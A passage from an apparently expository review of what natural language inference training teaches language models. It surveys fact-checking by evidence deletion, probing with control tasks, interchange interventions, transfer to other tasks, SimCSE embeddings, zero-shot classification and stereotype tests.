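4. GPT-4 writes another document with one of the sentences left out. If a check confirms that the fact no longer follows, the document doesn't support the claim.

MiniCheck shows that a small model can distinguish supported from unsupported statements about as well as GPT-4, on documents it hasn't seen. It doesn't show that the model learned to do this from NLI labels, because the training set combined 21,000 pairs from ANLI with 14,000 generated ones, and adding more of ANLI didn't help. To measure what each part contributed, researchers would have to train the same network on each part alone and repeat the evidence-deletion tests. The training also merged "neutral" with "contradiction", so the model's output doesn't distinguish a document that denies a statement from one that doesn't mention it.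 The model outputs a score, and developers choose the cut-off for counting a statement as supported, normally 0.5, so they can change part of the standard of evidence after training.

Large models can also judge a claim correctly while relying little on the document. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge FEVER claims and cite the sentences they relied on. They then deleted the cited sentences and asked again. The last column is calculated from their published scores and should be near zero for a model that relied on the sentences it cited.

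| Model | Correct with all the evidence (%) | Same label after deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87.2 | 39.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8 | 20.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2 | 85.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned with deletions | 95.7 | 0.9 |

Deng and colleagues attribute the persistent verdicts to remembered facts. Memory probably explains many of them, but a model may also have found other good evidence in what was left. When Thorne and colleagues asked experts for every sentence supporting "Akshay Kumar is an actor", one expert added 34. The 85.8% after ordinary fine-tuning is also less damning than it looks, because the researchers excluded claims labelled "not enough information", so that model had apparently never seen an example with that answer.

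Training with deletions almost eliminated the problem on FEVER. The effect carried over to claims about science, climate and COVID-19, where the model withdrew its verdict after the first deletion at least 92% of the time. But on the climate claims with all the evidence present, accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 84.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, perhaps because the model now withheld verdicts that the evidence justified.

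*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,913 claims from answers to questions about misleading Japanese social media posts. The models scored lower when they had to find the relevant passage in a longer source or in several sources. According to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), large models tend to answer instead of abstaining when the text they receive is insufficient. It also reports that no system in AVeriTeC, a recent competition on real-world claims, scored above 0.1 out of 1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence. Those systems also had to search for their evidence, so poor searches may have caused some of the failures.

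## What probing and interventions find inside trained models

Behavioural tests record only a model's answers, so they can miss knowledge that the model has but doesn't use. For example, BERT learned enough grammar in pretraining to distinguish who visited whom, but mostly didn't use it after training on MultiNLI. Researchers look for such knowledge in a model's internal states, the vectors that each layer computes between the input sentences and the output label.

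### What a probe's accuracy can mean

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a sentence from these vectors. To look for verb tense in an NLI model, researchers would do the following:

1. Train the model on NLI, then freeze its parameters.
2. Run it on new sentences, each marked past or present, and save the vector it produces for each one.
3. Train the probe to predict the tense from the vector alone.
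4. Measure the probe's accuracy on sentences that it hasn't seen.

High probe accuracy shows that the vectors contain information about tense. This is a weak result, because if a vector preserves the whole sentence, a powerful enough probe can extract anything a reader could infer from it. If a very simple probe succeeds, the information is also easy to extract. Neither result shows that the model uses the information, in the sense that changing it would change the model's NLI answers.

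Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*, probed for ten properties in networks trained on different tasks. The NLI versions were trained on SNLI and MultiNLI together. All versions, including the untrained ones, used the same pretrained word vectors. The table shows the percentage of sentences that the probes classified correctly for a BiLSTM, which processes the words in order in both directions, and a ConvNet, which combines neighbouring words.

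| Property | BiLSTM, untrained | BiLSTM, NLI | BiLSTM, translation | ConvNet, untrained | ConvNet, NLI | ConvNet, translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 89.2 | 86.7 | 90.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 90.4 |
| Singular or plural subject | 85.8 | 80.7 | 90.9 | 72.2 | 77.5 | 91.4 |
| Whether a random word replaced the original | 73.3 | 62.1 | 73.4 | 61.4 | 73.3 | 72.8 |
| Whether two clauses are in the wrong order | 68.3 | 66.8 | 76.2 | 59.6 | 71.0 | 75.1 |

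NLI training lowered this BiLSTM's scores on all ten properties and raised the ConvNet's on nine, so its effect on what a probe can find depends on the network's design. The property in the third row comes closest to world knowledge, since noticing that "spoonful" has replaced "ploy" takes some sense of what is plausible. There too, the BiLSTM's score fell and the ConvNet's rose. Probes usually scored higher on encoders trained on translation than on those trained on NLI, although the NLI-trained encoders did best on other practical tasks.

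Probes can also rely on shortcuts. In 95% of the sentences in the tense test, the main verb had the most common tense in the sentence, so a probe could succeed without identifying the main verb. A probe given only the average of the word vectors, which contains no information about word order, scored 89.1%.

Kim, Patel and colleagues (2019), in *Probing What Different NLP Tasks Teach Machines about Function Word Comprehension*, kept the network's design fixed and compared seven training tasks. Among these, NLI gave the best results on negation and conjunctions:

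| Training | Negation (%) | Conjunctions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 53 |
| Predicting the next word | 53 | 63 |
| Translation | 55 | 59 |
| MultiNLI | 59 | 68 |

The improvement on negation came from items with an explicit "not" rather than from opposites. It is hard to interpret because the negation items were themselves NLI pairs. Kim and colleagues tested them by training a further classifier on MultiNLI on top of each frozen encoder, which favoured the encoder already trained on MultiNLI. The conjunction test is cleaner because it only involves judging whether a sentence like "Rooms very clean but smelled very fresh" sounds natural. The 15-point gain on that test suggests that NLI training can make information about a function word easier to extract. BERT, a larger model with far more pretraining, scored 97% on the same test.

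### Finding a property that could not have mattered

If a probe finds tense in an NLI model, the model may have learned to track tense because the task requires it: "She left", for example, doesn't entail "She is leaving". Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this explanation in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks only on the 69,652 MultiNLI training pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help predict the label. They trained other copies of the networks on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs, then probed both. They did the same with pairs whose subjects were all singular, and again with pairs whose objects were all singular.

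These are the probe accuracies for one of their networks, a BiLSTM that averages its states. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Pretrained word vectors, ordinary pairs | Pretrained word vectors, property useless | Random word vectors, ordinary pairs | Random word vectors, property useless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
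| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Whether the property could matter made almost no difference, but starting from random word vectors instead of pretrained ones had a large effect. A lot of the information therefore came from the text used to pretrain the vectors.

The program that sorted sentences by tense agreed with the standard labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably got through the selection. A second experiment avoided this problem by using artificial strings. One string "entailed" another if both began with the same letter, a or b. The researchers inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random. Probes could still detect the c with accuracy well above chance, though accuracy was lower in smaller networks. All of these networks were older designs, and Ravichander and colleagues left models like BERT to later work.

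Their result blocks the step from "the model encodes tense" to "the model learned tense because NLI needs it". A successful probe supports the second claim only if success is more likely when the task needs the property than when it doesn't:

odds after the probe = odds before × P(success | needed) / P(success | not needed)

If the probe succeeds equally often in both cases, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. The same reasoning applies to facts. Suppose a probe could recover from BERT's internal states the fact that milk spoils in the heat. BERT would then have that information in some form, but it might not have learned it from the NLI labels, and it might not use it to judge whether Rosa's milk has gone sour.

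### Control tasks

A probe has its own parameters and training data, so it may learn the answers itself instead of finding them in the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this with a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary has a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. No language model could have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them word by word. The paper defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

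They probed ELMo, a network pretrained to predict words, for parts of speech such as noun and verb:

| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real labels, but the second could have got much of its score by memorising words.

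Some papers criticize selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike language because it gives each word only one random label, while a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that looked unselective because it scored 74% on random labels, though other evidence suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that a model's states can't help with a random task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control to address a more specific concern. Its probes predict whether transplanting a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. When the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, all 50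 of the main probes did worse than on the real labels.

For NLI, control tasks are only a partial remedy. They help rule out memorisation by the probe, but Ravichander and colleagues had already guarded against that by testing their probes on verbs and nouns absent from the probes' training data. The probes could still detect properties that were useless for the task. A control task also can't show which stage of training supplied the information, or whether the model uses it.

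### Swapping internal states

Researchers can test whether a model uses some information by changing that information and seeing whether the answer changes. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains this method with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose researchers think the network first adds the first two numbers and stores their sum at a particular location. They run it on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the vector at that location with the one from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If they are right, the network should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The paper calls this swap an interchange intervention.

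In their earlier study of "not", Geiger and colleagues used swaps to test whether BERT follows a simple algorithm: find out which of the two changed words is more general, then reverse the inference if the sentences contain "not". With sentences added to the two word pairs in their illustration, a swap works like this:

1. Run BERT on the premise "They are not planting trees" and the hypothesis "They are not planting elms". The correct label is entailment.
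2. Run it on "They saw pugs" and "They saw dogs". The correct label is again entailment, but this time the specific word is in the premise.
3. Run the first pair again, replacing the vector for "elms" in one layer with the vector for "dogs" from the same layer.
4. See whether the answer changes to neutral.

If that vector stores the relation between the words, BERT should now treat the first pair as going from specific to general. Because the sentences contain "not", its answer should then change from entailment to neutral. If the vector stores only the final label, the answer should stay the same, because both pairs were entailments.

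After training on SNLI alone, BERT answered as if it looked up the relation and skipped the reversal. The evidence about this version is purely behavioural, because the researchers ran swaps only on the version that had learned the reversal from extra training on pairs with "not".

Probes could recover the relation between the words from 34 of the 36 locations examined. Using preliminary swaps, the researchers identified one promising location, the third-layer vector for the changed word in the hypothesis. They then ran about seven million swaps there, one for every ordered pair of examples, and looked for groups in which every swap had the effect that the algorithm predicts. The largest group had 98 examples, so all 9,506 swaps between different members had the predicted effect. Even a group of more than 20 would be extremely unlikely by chance.

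That is good evidence that BERT used the relation in those 98 examples, but they make up less than 4% of the dataset and contain only 13 of its 69 specific nouns. BERT may have learned the procedure only for a limited set of words, or it may have stored the relation elsewhere for other words. The search method could also have missed larger groups of examples.

The 2021 study applied the method to artificial sentences with several quantifiers, such as "Every baker eats no bread". BERT and a BiLSTM were both nearly perfect on their training data, but on new examples BERT scored 88.5% and the BiLSTM 46.3%. Swaps showed that BERT partly followed the step-by-step logic used to generate the labels, while the BiLSTM hardly did. Probes could detect the relation between the objects of the two sentences at nearly every location, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few. This gap remained after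 correcting the probes for selectivity.

The researchers trained both networks to predict the relation between each pair of matching phrases as well as the final label. Because this taught the intermediate steps directly, the result is limited evidence about ordinary NLI training. The comparison also can't isolate what the labels taught, because BERT was pretrained and the BiLSTM started from random parameters.

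*Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) reduced an NLI model's vectors to a few directions chosen by a probe, then gradually added more back. Directions that encoded the entailment label restored accuracy almost immediately. Directions that encoded whether a context reverses inferences, as "not" does, didn't restore it much faster than other directions from the original vectors, so the experiment couldn't establish that the model depended on them.

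### What fine-tuning changes, and where

If NLI training taught BERT a great deal about language, probes should find more linguistic information in BERT afterwards. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) probed the smaller BERT before and after fine-tuning on MultiNLI, along with a BERT with random parameters for comparison. Each probe's score, out of 100, combines the share of instances it finds with the share of its predictions that are correct.

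| Property | Pretrained BERT | Change after MultiNLI | Difference for random BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.5 | −0.2 | −13.6 |
| Type of phrase | 84.4 | −2.2 | −12.9 |
| Who did what to whom | 92.9 | −0.4 | −15.0 |
| Traits of participants, such as being sentient | 84.6 | −0.7 | −12.2 |
| Relation between two nouns, such as cause and effect | 79.5 | −0.8 | −40.5 |

The scores for the three properties not shown here also fell slightly. Most of the changes are no larger than the variation between fine-tuning runs, about 0.7 points, so NLI training added or erased little that these probes could detect. After fine-tuning, BERT therefore probably still encoded the grammatical information that it did not use on HANS.

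Merchant and colleagues found that fine-tuning BERT on MultiNLI mainly changed the top few of its 12 layers, whereas training it to analyse grammar changed the network from about the fifth layer up. They took 5,000 words in context and measured how similar the words' vectors were to one another at each layer, before and after fine-tuning. If a layer hasn't changed much, words that were similar before should still be similar. Freezing some layers during fine-tuning confirmed that NLI needed relatively shallow changes. Fine-tuning also had less effect on the vectors of sentences unlike the training data, which fits the drop in accuracy when models are tested on another NLI corpus.

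These results fit the idea that NLI training mostly teaches a pretrained model to turn what it already represents into a label. They don't prove it, since a small change in a vector can have a large effect on an answer, and none of the eight probes tested for everyday facts like milk going sour.

### Validity and plausibility in large models

Work on large models has concentrated on syllogisms. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) traced how models complete arguments of the form "All A are B, all B are C, so all A are …". It found evidence of three stages. The model first tends to repeat the first premise, which would give B. It then suppresses B, which appears in both premises. Finally, certain attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between words, bring C to the output. The mechanism was still necessary when everyday words replaced the letters. The paper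 concludes that it develops during pretraining. At least one simple kind of inference, then, doesn't have to come from NLI labels.

Belief can interfere with such inferences, and Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the cause inside ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. When Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, it got these percentages of syllogisms right:

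| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 60.9 |
| Invalid | 67.5 | 98.0 |

To find a "validity direction" for each layer, the researchers averaged the model's vectors over the arguments it classified as valid and subtracted the average over those it classified as invalid. They made a "plausibility direction" in the same way from single statements that the model classified as true or false. In the later layers, adding or subtracting either direction could reverse nearly all of the model's answers on the matching task.

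The validity and plausibility directions were also similar. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.53 to 0.64, compared with at most 0.13 between validity and two control concepts. Adding either direction changed the models' judgements of the other concept. Models whose two directions were more similar tended to show more belief bias.

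Part of the similarity could arise because the researchers built the validity direction by sorting arguments according to the model's own answers, which were already biased. If the four types of argument are equally common, about 68% of those that Qwen2.5-32B called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with 33% of those it called invalid, so the difference between the two groups' averages would partly reflect plausibility. But the similarity was just as high when the models reasoned step by step and the bias nearly vanished. The biased sorting therefore can't be the whole explanation, and similar directions don't always produce biased answers. The directions may also both partly represent approval in general, since "valid" and "true" are both approving labels. The control concepts (harmless or harmful, general or specific) don't fully rule this out.

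Bertolazzi and colleagues prompted these models without fine-tuning them on NLI, so their study can't show what training on NLI labels adds. Its results also may not carry over to ordinary NLI items. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) found that plausibility had only a small effect on simple NLI items, where accuracy was high, and a much larger effect on syllogisms.

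### Looking for a standard of evidence

A search of the literature in late 2026 found no probe or intervention that directly tests whether a model has a standard of evidence. The closest work was *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026), which trains an estimator to predict, from a question and the available evidence, how likely a model is to answer correctly. It counts evidence as sufficient when the evidence and the model's own knowledge together lead to the right answer. By that measure, a sentence in which Google praises YouTube could be sufficient evidence that Google owns YouTube if the model already knows that it does. This measure is useful for deciding whether to look for more information, but NLI labels depend on what the premise itself supports.

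A direct test would have to separate a model's estimate of how likely a hypothesis is from the threshold at which the model calls it entailed. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of a pretrained model on the same pairs, labelling hypotheses as entailed if they are rated at least 80% likely for one copy and at least 98% likely for the other. They could then transplant the top layers of one copy into the other. If the threshold is in those layers, the receiving copy should change its answers on hypotheses rated between 80% and 98% likely and on few others.

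Relevance needs a separate test because a hypothesis can be almost certain even when the premise doesn't support it. "Rosa did not win the jackpot" is almost certain whether the premise is that she bought a ticket or that she checked her ticket and found that it had lost, but only the second premise supports it. A model that applies the relevance condition must represent that difference somewhere, and copying the right internal state from the second pair into the first should change the model's answer from neutral to entailment. When both premises are relevant, the same kind of swap should not change the answer. *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models* (Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas, 2023) makes the same distinction using changes to the input sentences. It measures a model's sensitivity to changes that should affect the answer separately from its robustness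 to changes that shouldn't.

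## What carries over from inference training to other tasks

If NLI training teaches a model general facts about the world or a general way of weighing evidence, the model should also improve at tasks with different labels, such as judging whether a review is favourable. But it could also improve because it got used to reading two sentences and choosing a label, or because it received extra training that would have worked as well with other data. What each result below shows therefore depends on its control, a comparison model trained without inference labels.

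### Reusing a sentence encoder

Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017), in *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a network made up of an encoder and a classifier on SNLI. The encoder turned the premise into a vector u and the hypothesis into a vector v, each with 4,096 numbers. The classifier predicted a label from u, v, their differences |u − v| and their products u∗v. The team then discarded this classifier, froze the encoder and trained a simple linear classifier on the encoder's vectors for each new task.

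They compared this encoder with two others of the same design, one with random weights and one trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. All three used the same pretrained word vectors. The figures are percentages correct, except in the last row, which gives the correlation with people's similarity ratings, multiplied by 100.

| Task | Random weights | Trained on film reviews | Trained on SNLI |
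|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | 81.3 | 83.7 | 84.6 |
| Opinion or fact | 89.6 | 90.2 | 92.1 |
| Type of question | 85.8 | 86.0 | 88.7 |
| Paraphrases | 73.2 | 72.7 | 75.1 |
| Inference (SICK) | 83.4 | 83.1 | 86.3 |
| Similarity of sentences | 39 | 55 | 68 |

SNLI training raised accuracy on all eight classification tasks, but only by 1.1 to 3.3 points over an encoder with random weights. The word vectors and an untrained encoder therefore provided most of the accuracy. The SNLI encoder also beat the one trained on reviews, but SNLI is about eight times as large as the review dataset, so this comparison doesn't control for the amount of training data. The large gain on similarity is less impressive because a plain average of another set of pretrained word vectors scored 63 without any labels.

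A better SNLI score did not always mean a better encoder. One design scored 82.5% on SNLI and another 78.2%, but the second did a point better on the other tasks. Conneau and colleagues suspect that the first had specialised in the parts of a sentence that matter for SNLI. But the design that did best on SNLI also did best on the other tasks, so the two skills are somewhat related.

### Fine-tuning twice

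Researchers can fine-tune a fully pretrained network on NLI first and then on the target task. Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018), in *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, tried this with the larger BERT and included two controls. One used 364,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, labelled by whether the two questions mean the same thing. These pairs have the two-sentence format of NLI but different labels. The other used 600,000 single sentences from books, half of which had some words swapped, and the model had to spot the altered ones.

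| First fine-tuned on | RTE | Question answering | Similarity | Paraphrases | Sentiment | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.0 | 89.4 | 90.3 | 89.0 | 92.5 | 62.1 |
| Question pairs | 74.7 | 89.5 | 90.9 | 88.7 | 93.1 | 56.8 |
| Swapped words | 59.6 | 88.0 | 88.7 | 82.8 | 92.1 | 52.4 |
| MultiNLI | 83.4 | 90.5 | 91.0 | 89.5 | 93.2 | 59.8 |

Training on MultiNLI raised BERT's score on RTE by 13.4 points, while the gains and losses on the other five tasks nearly cancelled out. RTE is itself an NLI dataset, with only 2,500 training pairs, so this result is weak evidence on whether the training taught anything general. Training on the question pairs produced about a third of that gain, so some of it may come from practice with the sentence-pair format. Extra training alone doesn't explain the gain, since training on the swapped-word task made BERT worse.

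The controls gave a different result for GPT, an early OpenAI model. Its RTE score rose from 58.1 to 67.9 after training on MultiNLI, but it also rose to 66.1 after training on the swapped-word task, which involves no inference. Phang and colleagues point out that BERT had practice in pretraining at summing up a text for a classifier, and GPT did not. Most of GPT's gain therefore probably came from learning to classify rather than learning to infer.

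MultiNLI training also made later fine-tuning more reliable. With 5,000 examples of the sentiment task, it reduced the number of runs that ended near chance from five out of 20 to one. This is useful to developers, but it doesn't show whether the model learned world knowledge or standards of evidence.

### Where inference training helps and where it harms

In *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding*, Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa on one of 11 first tasks and then on one of ten target tasks, with three runs for every combination. Their results can be used to compare MultiNLI with Cosmos QA, a set of 25,588 multiple-choice questions about causes and effects in everyday stories.

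| Target task | Score without a first task | Change after MultiNLI | Change after Cosmos QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answers a paragraph supports (MultiRC) | 47.4 | +6.5 | +10.1 |
| RTE | 83.5 | +3.1 | +5.1 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 86.6 | +1.4 | +1.1 |
| Plausible causes and effects (COPA) | 86.0 | −0.7 | +6.0 |
| Missing names in news stories (ReCoRD) | 86.0 | −1.6 | −0.1 |
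| General common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 74.0 | −2.6 | +0.1 |
| Average of all ten tasks | 78.2 | +0.7 | +2.6 |

Training on MultiNLI improved performance on tasks where a text had to support an answer, and slightly reduced it on questions that depend on common sense, as you would expect if NLI labels teach a model more about judging support than about the world. But training on Cosmos QA, which has a fifteenth as many examples, helped more on two of the three tasks about support, so models can learn that skill without NLI labels. Differences of less than a point could easily be due to chance.

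The losses may come from forgetting. Pruksachatkun and colleagues found that models that did better on tests resembling RoBERTa's pretraining, such as noticing that a random word had replaced the original, also did better on the target tasks. MultiNLI training lowered the score on that word-replacement test by 1.2 points, so fine-tuning on NLI may make a model forget a little of its world knowledge.

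### More data and cleaner data

If shortcuts in MultiNLI keep models from learning something more general, cleaner data should transfer better. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues designed their new ways of writing NLI pairs partly to test this. Besides the three alternatives that reduced giveaway words, they tried a contrast procedure. Annotators saw two similar sentences and had to write a sentence that was true of only the first, or one that was false of only the first. The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, RoBERTa and XLNet, on each dataset and then on eight target tasks. The table gives the average scores.

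| First fine-tuned on | Pairs | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 67.3 | 62.7 |
| Pairs written as for MultiNLI | 8,500 | 72.2 | 67.7 |
| Pairs with whole paragraphs as premises | 8,500 | 70.3 | 67.3 |
| Hypotheses edited from a similar sentence | 8,500 | 70.3 | 67.2 |
| Hypotheses edited from the premise | 8,500 | 69.6 | 67.0 |
| Contrast procedure | 8,500 | 69.2 | 66.3 |
| Sample of MultiNLI | 8,500 | 71.0 | 67.6 |
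| Sample of ANLI's combined training data | 8,500 | 70.5 | 67.2 |
| All of MultiNLI | 393,000 | 70.0 | 67.7 |
| All of ANLI's combined training data | 1.1 million | 70.4 | 68.1 |

None of the four new procedures beat the ordinary one with either model. The ordinary procedure's lead with RoBERTa is less reliable than it looks, since more than half of it comes from about ten of the 104 items in a pronoun test. With XLNet the lead was only 0.4 points. Still, editing the premise removed most of the giveaway words without improving transfer, so those words were probably not what limited transfer from the other datasets.

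The ANLI result is weaker evidence about adversarial writing, because the combined data include SNLI and MultiNLI, and only about one pair in seven was written to fool a model.

Training on all of MultiNLI helped no more than training on a sample one forty-sixth as large. If the models had gained from facts in the pairs, more pairs should have helped more. A few thousand examples are enough to teach a format, or roughly what counts as support, but not much about the world. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues suggest that longer training may instead make a model forget more of its pretraining, which would hide any further gain. They also had no control with 8,500 examples of a different task, so their results can't separate the effect of inference training from that of other labelled practice.

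### Entailment as a sign of similarity

Developers also use NLI pairs to train sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a program compares to find sentences with similar meanings. Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, treated an entailed hypothesis as a sentence that belongs near its premise, and a contradictory one as a sentence that belongs far away. Suppose premise i has the vector hᵢ, its entailed hypothesis hᵢ⁺ and its contradictory hypothesis hᵢ⁻. The loss is

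ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(s(hᵢ, hᵢ⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ ( exp(s(hᵢ, hⱼ⁺)/τ) + exp(s(hᵢ, hⱼ⁻)/τ) ) ]

where s is the cosine similarity of two vectors, τ is a constant that controls how much small differences matter, and j runs over all the premises in the same training batch. To lower the loss, training moves the premise towards its own entailed hypothesis and away from every other hypothesis in the batch. The contradiction is called a hard negative because it usually shares the premise's subject and is easy to mistake for a match.

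A batch might contain one premise, "Two dogs are running through a field", with the entailed hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" and the contradiction "The pets are sitting on a couch". If the premise's cosine is 0.8 with the entailed hypothesis and 0.7 with the contradiction, and τ is 0.1, the fraction is e⁸/(e⁸ + e⁷), or 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If training lowers the cosine with the contradiction to 0.4, the fraction rises to 0.98 and the loss falls to 0.02.

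The team tested BERT by comparing the cosines between its sentence vectors with people's ratings of how similar the sentences are. For the control without labels, they paired each sentence with itself and used random changes inside the network to produce two slightly different vectors.

| Pairs treated as similar | Correlation × 100 |
|---|---|
| The same sentence twice, no labels | 82.5 |
| Premise and entailed hypothesis | 84.9 |
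| Premise and neutral hypothesis | 82.9 |
| Premise and contradictory hypothesis | 77.6 |
| Entailed hypothesis, with the contradiction as a hard negative | 86.2 |

The neutral pairs are a good control because they come from the same datasets, are equal in number, and differ only in the label. Training on them gave almost no improvement, so the gain from entailment pairs doesn't come from extra training or sentence style.

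But the label may have helped only as a sign of similarity. An entailed caption usually repeats part of what the premise describes, while a neutral one adds something new. The method also can't represent the direction of an inference, because the cosine similarity s(a, b) always equals s(b, a). "Two dogs are running" entails "Two animals are running" but not the reverse, and the pair gets the same score in either order. *Contrastive Learning of Sentence Embeddings from Scratch* (2023) likewise attributes the benefit of NLI data to better examples of similar and dissimilar sentences.

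### Classifying texts without examples

An NLI model can sort texts into categories that it has never seen in training. Yin, Hay and Roth (2019), in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, turned each category into a hypothesis:

1. Use the text as the premise.
2. Write a hypothesis for each category, such as "This text is about sport".
3. Choose the category whose hypothesis the model considers most likely to be entailed.

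Some researchers argue that people do something like natural language inference when they ask themselves whether a text is about sport. Some models trained on inference do well on other tasks. In *Logic Against Bias*, Luo and Glass (2023) trained a DeBERTa model with about 350 million parameters on MultiNLI and tested it on four other tasks without giving it any examples. It averaged 82.9%, compared with 79.6% for FLAN, a model about 400 times as large that had received a few examples. However, one of the four tasks was RTE, which is itself an inference task, and they didn't test a copy of the model without NLI training.

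Ma, Yao and colleagues (2021) included that control in *Issues with Entailment-based Zero-shot Text Classification*. BERT learns in pretraining to predict whether one sentence followed another, so they used it to predict whether the text and a sentence such as "It is related with sports" belonged together. The first four columns give accuracy, and the last two give a score that combines missed and false labels.

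| Model | Question topics | News topics | Film reviews | Voice commands | Emotions | Emergency needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common category | 10.0 | 25.0 | 50.9 | 17.7 | 5.9 | 11.0 |
| BERT trained on RTE | 43.8 | 56.7 | 52.5 | 56.4 | 12.6 | 37.2 |
| BERT trained on FEVER | 40.1 | 78.3 | 71.7 | 69.4 | 24.7 | 21.0 |
| BERT trained on MultiNLI, best run | 49.1 | 77.7 | 67.5 | 77.6 | 19.9 | 14.5 |
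| BERT without NLI training | 53.1 | 78.3 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 16.1 | 19.9 |

When the sentence about the category came before the text, BERT without NLI training beat the best MultiNLI run on five of the six tasks. In the usual order, with the text first, it did so on only three. Either way, much of the ability to match a text with a category came from pretraining.

NLI training may have taught models when to withhold a label. In the data on emergency needs, the most common label is "none", for texts that fit no category. BERT without NLI training accepted six to eight categories per text on average, while the models trained on RTE and MultiNLI accepted about one, which is close to the correct number. These two models seem to apply a stricter standard of evidence, but the model trained on FEVER accepted as many categories as BERT without NLI training, and the MultiNLI model's choices were still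 poor.

The results also varied widely between runs. Five models trained on MultiNLI scored 90.0 to 90.8% on held-out NLI pairs, but 27 to 50% on question topics and 50 to 78% on news topics. *A weakly supervised textual entailment approach to zero-shot text classification* (2023) also reports no linear relation between how well a model does on entailment and how well it classifies texts, and reports that longer fine-tuning can make classification worse.

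Ma and colleagues suspect that the models rely on surface cues. When they shuffled the words of each input, the MultiNLI model's accuracy rose slightly on both topic tasks and fell by 6.4 points on film reviews. This is not a serious flaw for topics, since a person could also recognise a sports report from its shuffled words. A clearer example is a voice command to rate a book, which the FEVER model misclassified because it contained the word "zero" but classified correctly with another number. Training methods that made the models more robust on HANS did not consistently improve classification. *LIME* (2022) reports that further training on a model's own confident predictions reduces the instability considerably, but this also trains the model on the target task.

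### Stereotypes and the neutral label

NLI training might also teach a model not to draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't support, such as that a nurse is a woman. Luo and Glass tested this with stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. If a model prefers the stereotyped sentence in a share q of cases, its fairness score is min(q, 1 − q)/0.5, so a model that prefers each kind equally often scores 100%. A model that chose at random would also score 100%, so they separately tested whether the models recognised that an aunt is feminine and an uncle masculine, a test on which guessing scores 50%.

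They used each MultiNLI model in two ways, comparing either its exact scores for the two sentences or only the labels it gave them.

| Model | Fairness, general stereotypes (%) | Fairness, professions (%) | Gender recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, pretraining only | 89.9 | 91.3 | 64.1 |
| BERT, SimCSE with NLI pairs | 74.8 | 30.5 | 97.2 |
| BERT, MultiNLI, exact scores | 87.5 | 68.6 | 100.0 |
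| BERT, MultiNLI, labels only | 95.8 | 98.4 | 75.0 |
| DeBERTa, pretraining only | 99.7 | 73.5 | 53.5 |
| DeBERTa, MultiNLI, exact scores | 89.2 | 80.6 | 100.0 |
| DeBERTa, MultiNLI, labels only | 95.7 | 97.5 | 97.5 |

Luo and Glass conclude that entailment models are fairer because they learn logic instead of similarity. The SimCSE row supports part of this. SimCSE also trained on NLI pairs, but it learned to place similar sentences together and was far more stereotyped than the entailment models, so the content of the pairs doesn't remove stereotypes.

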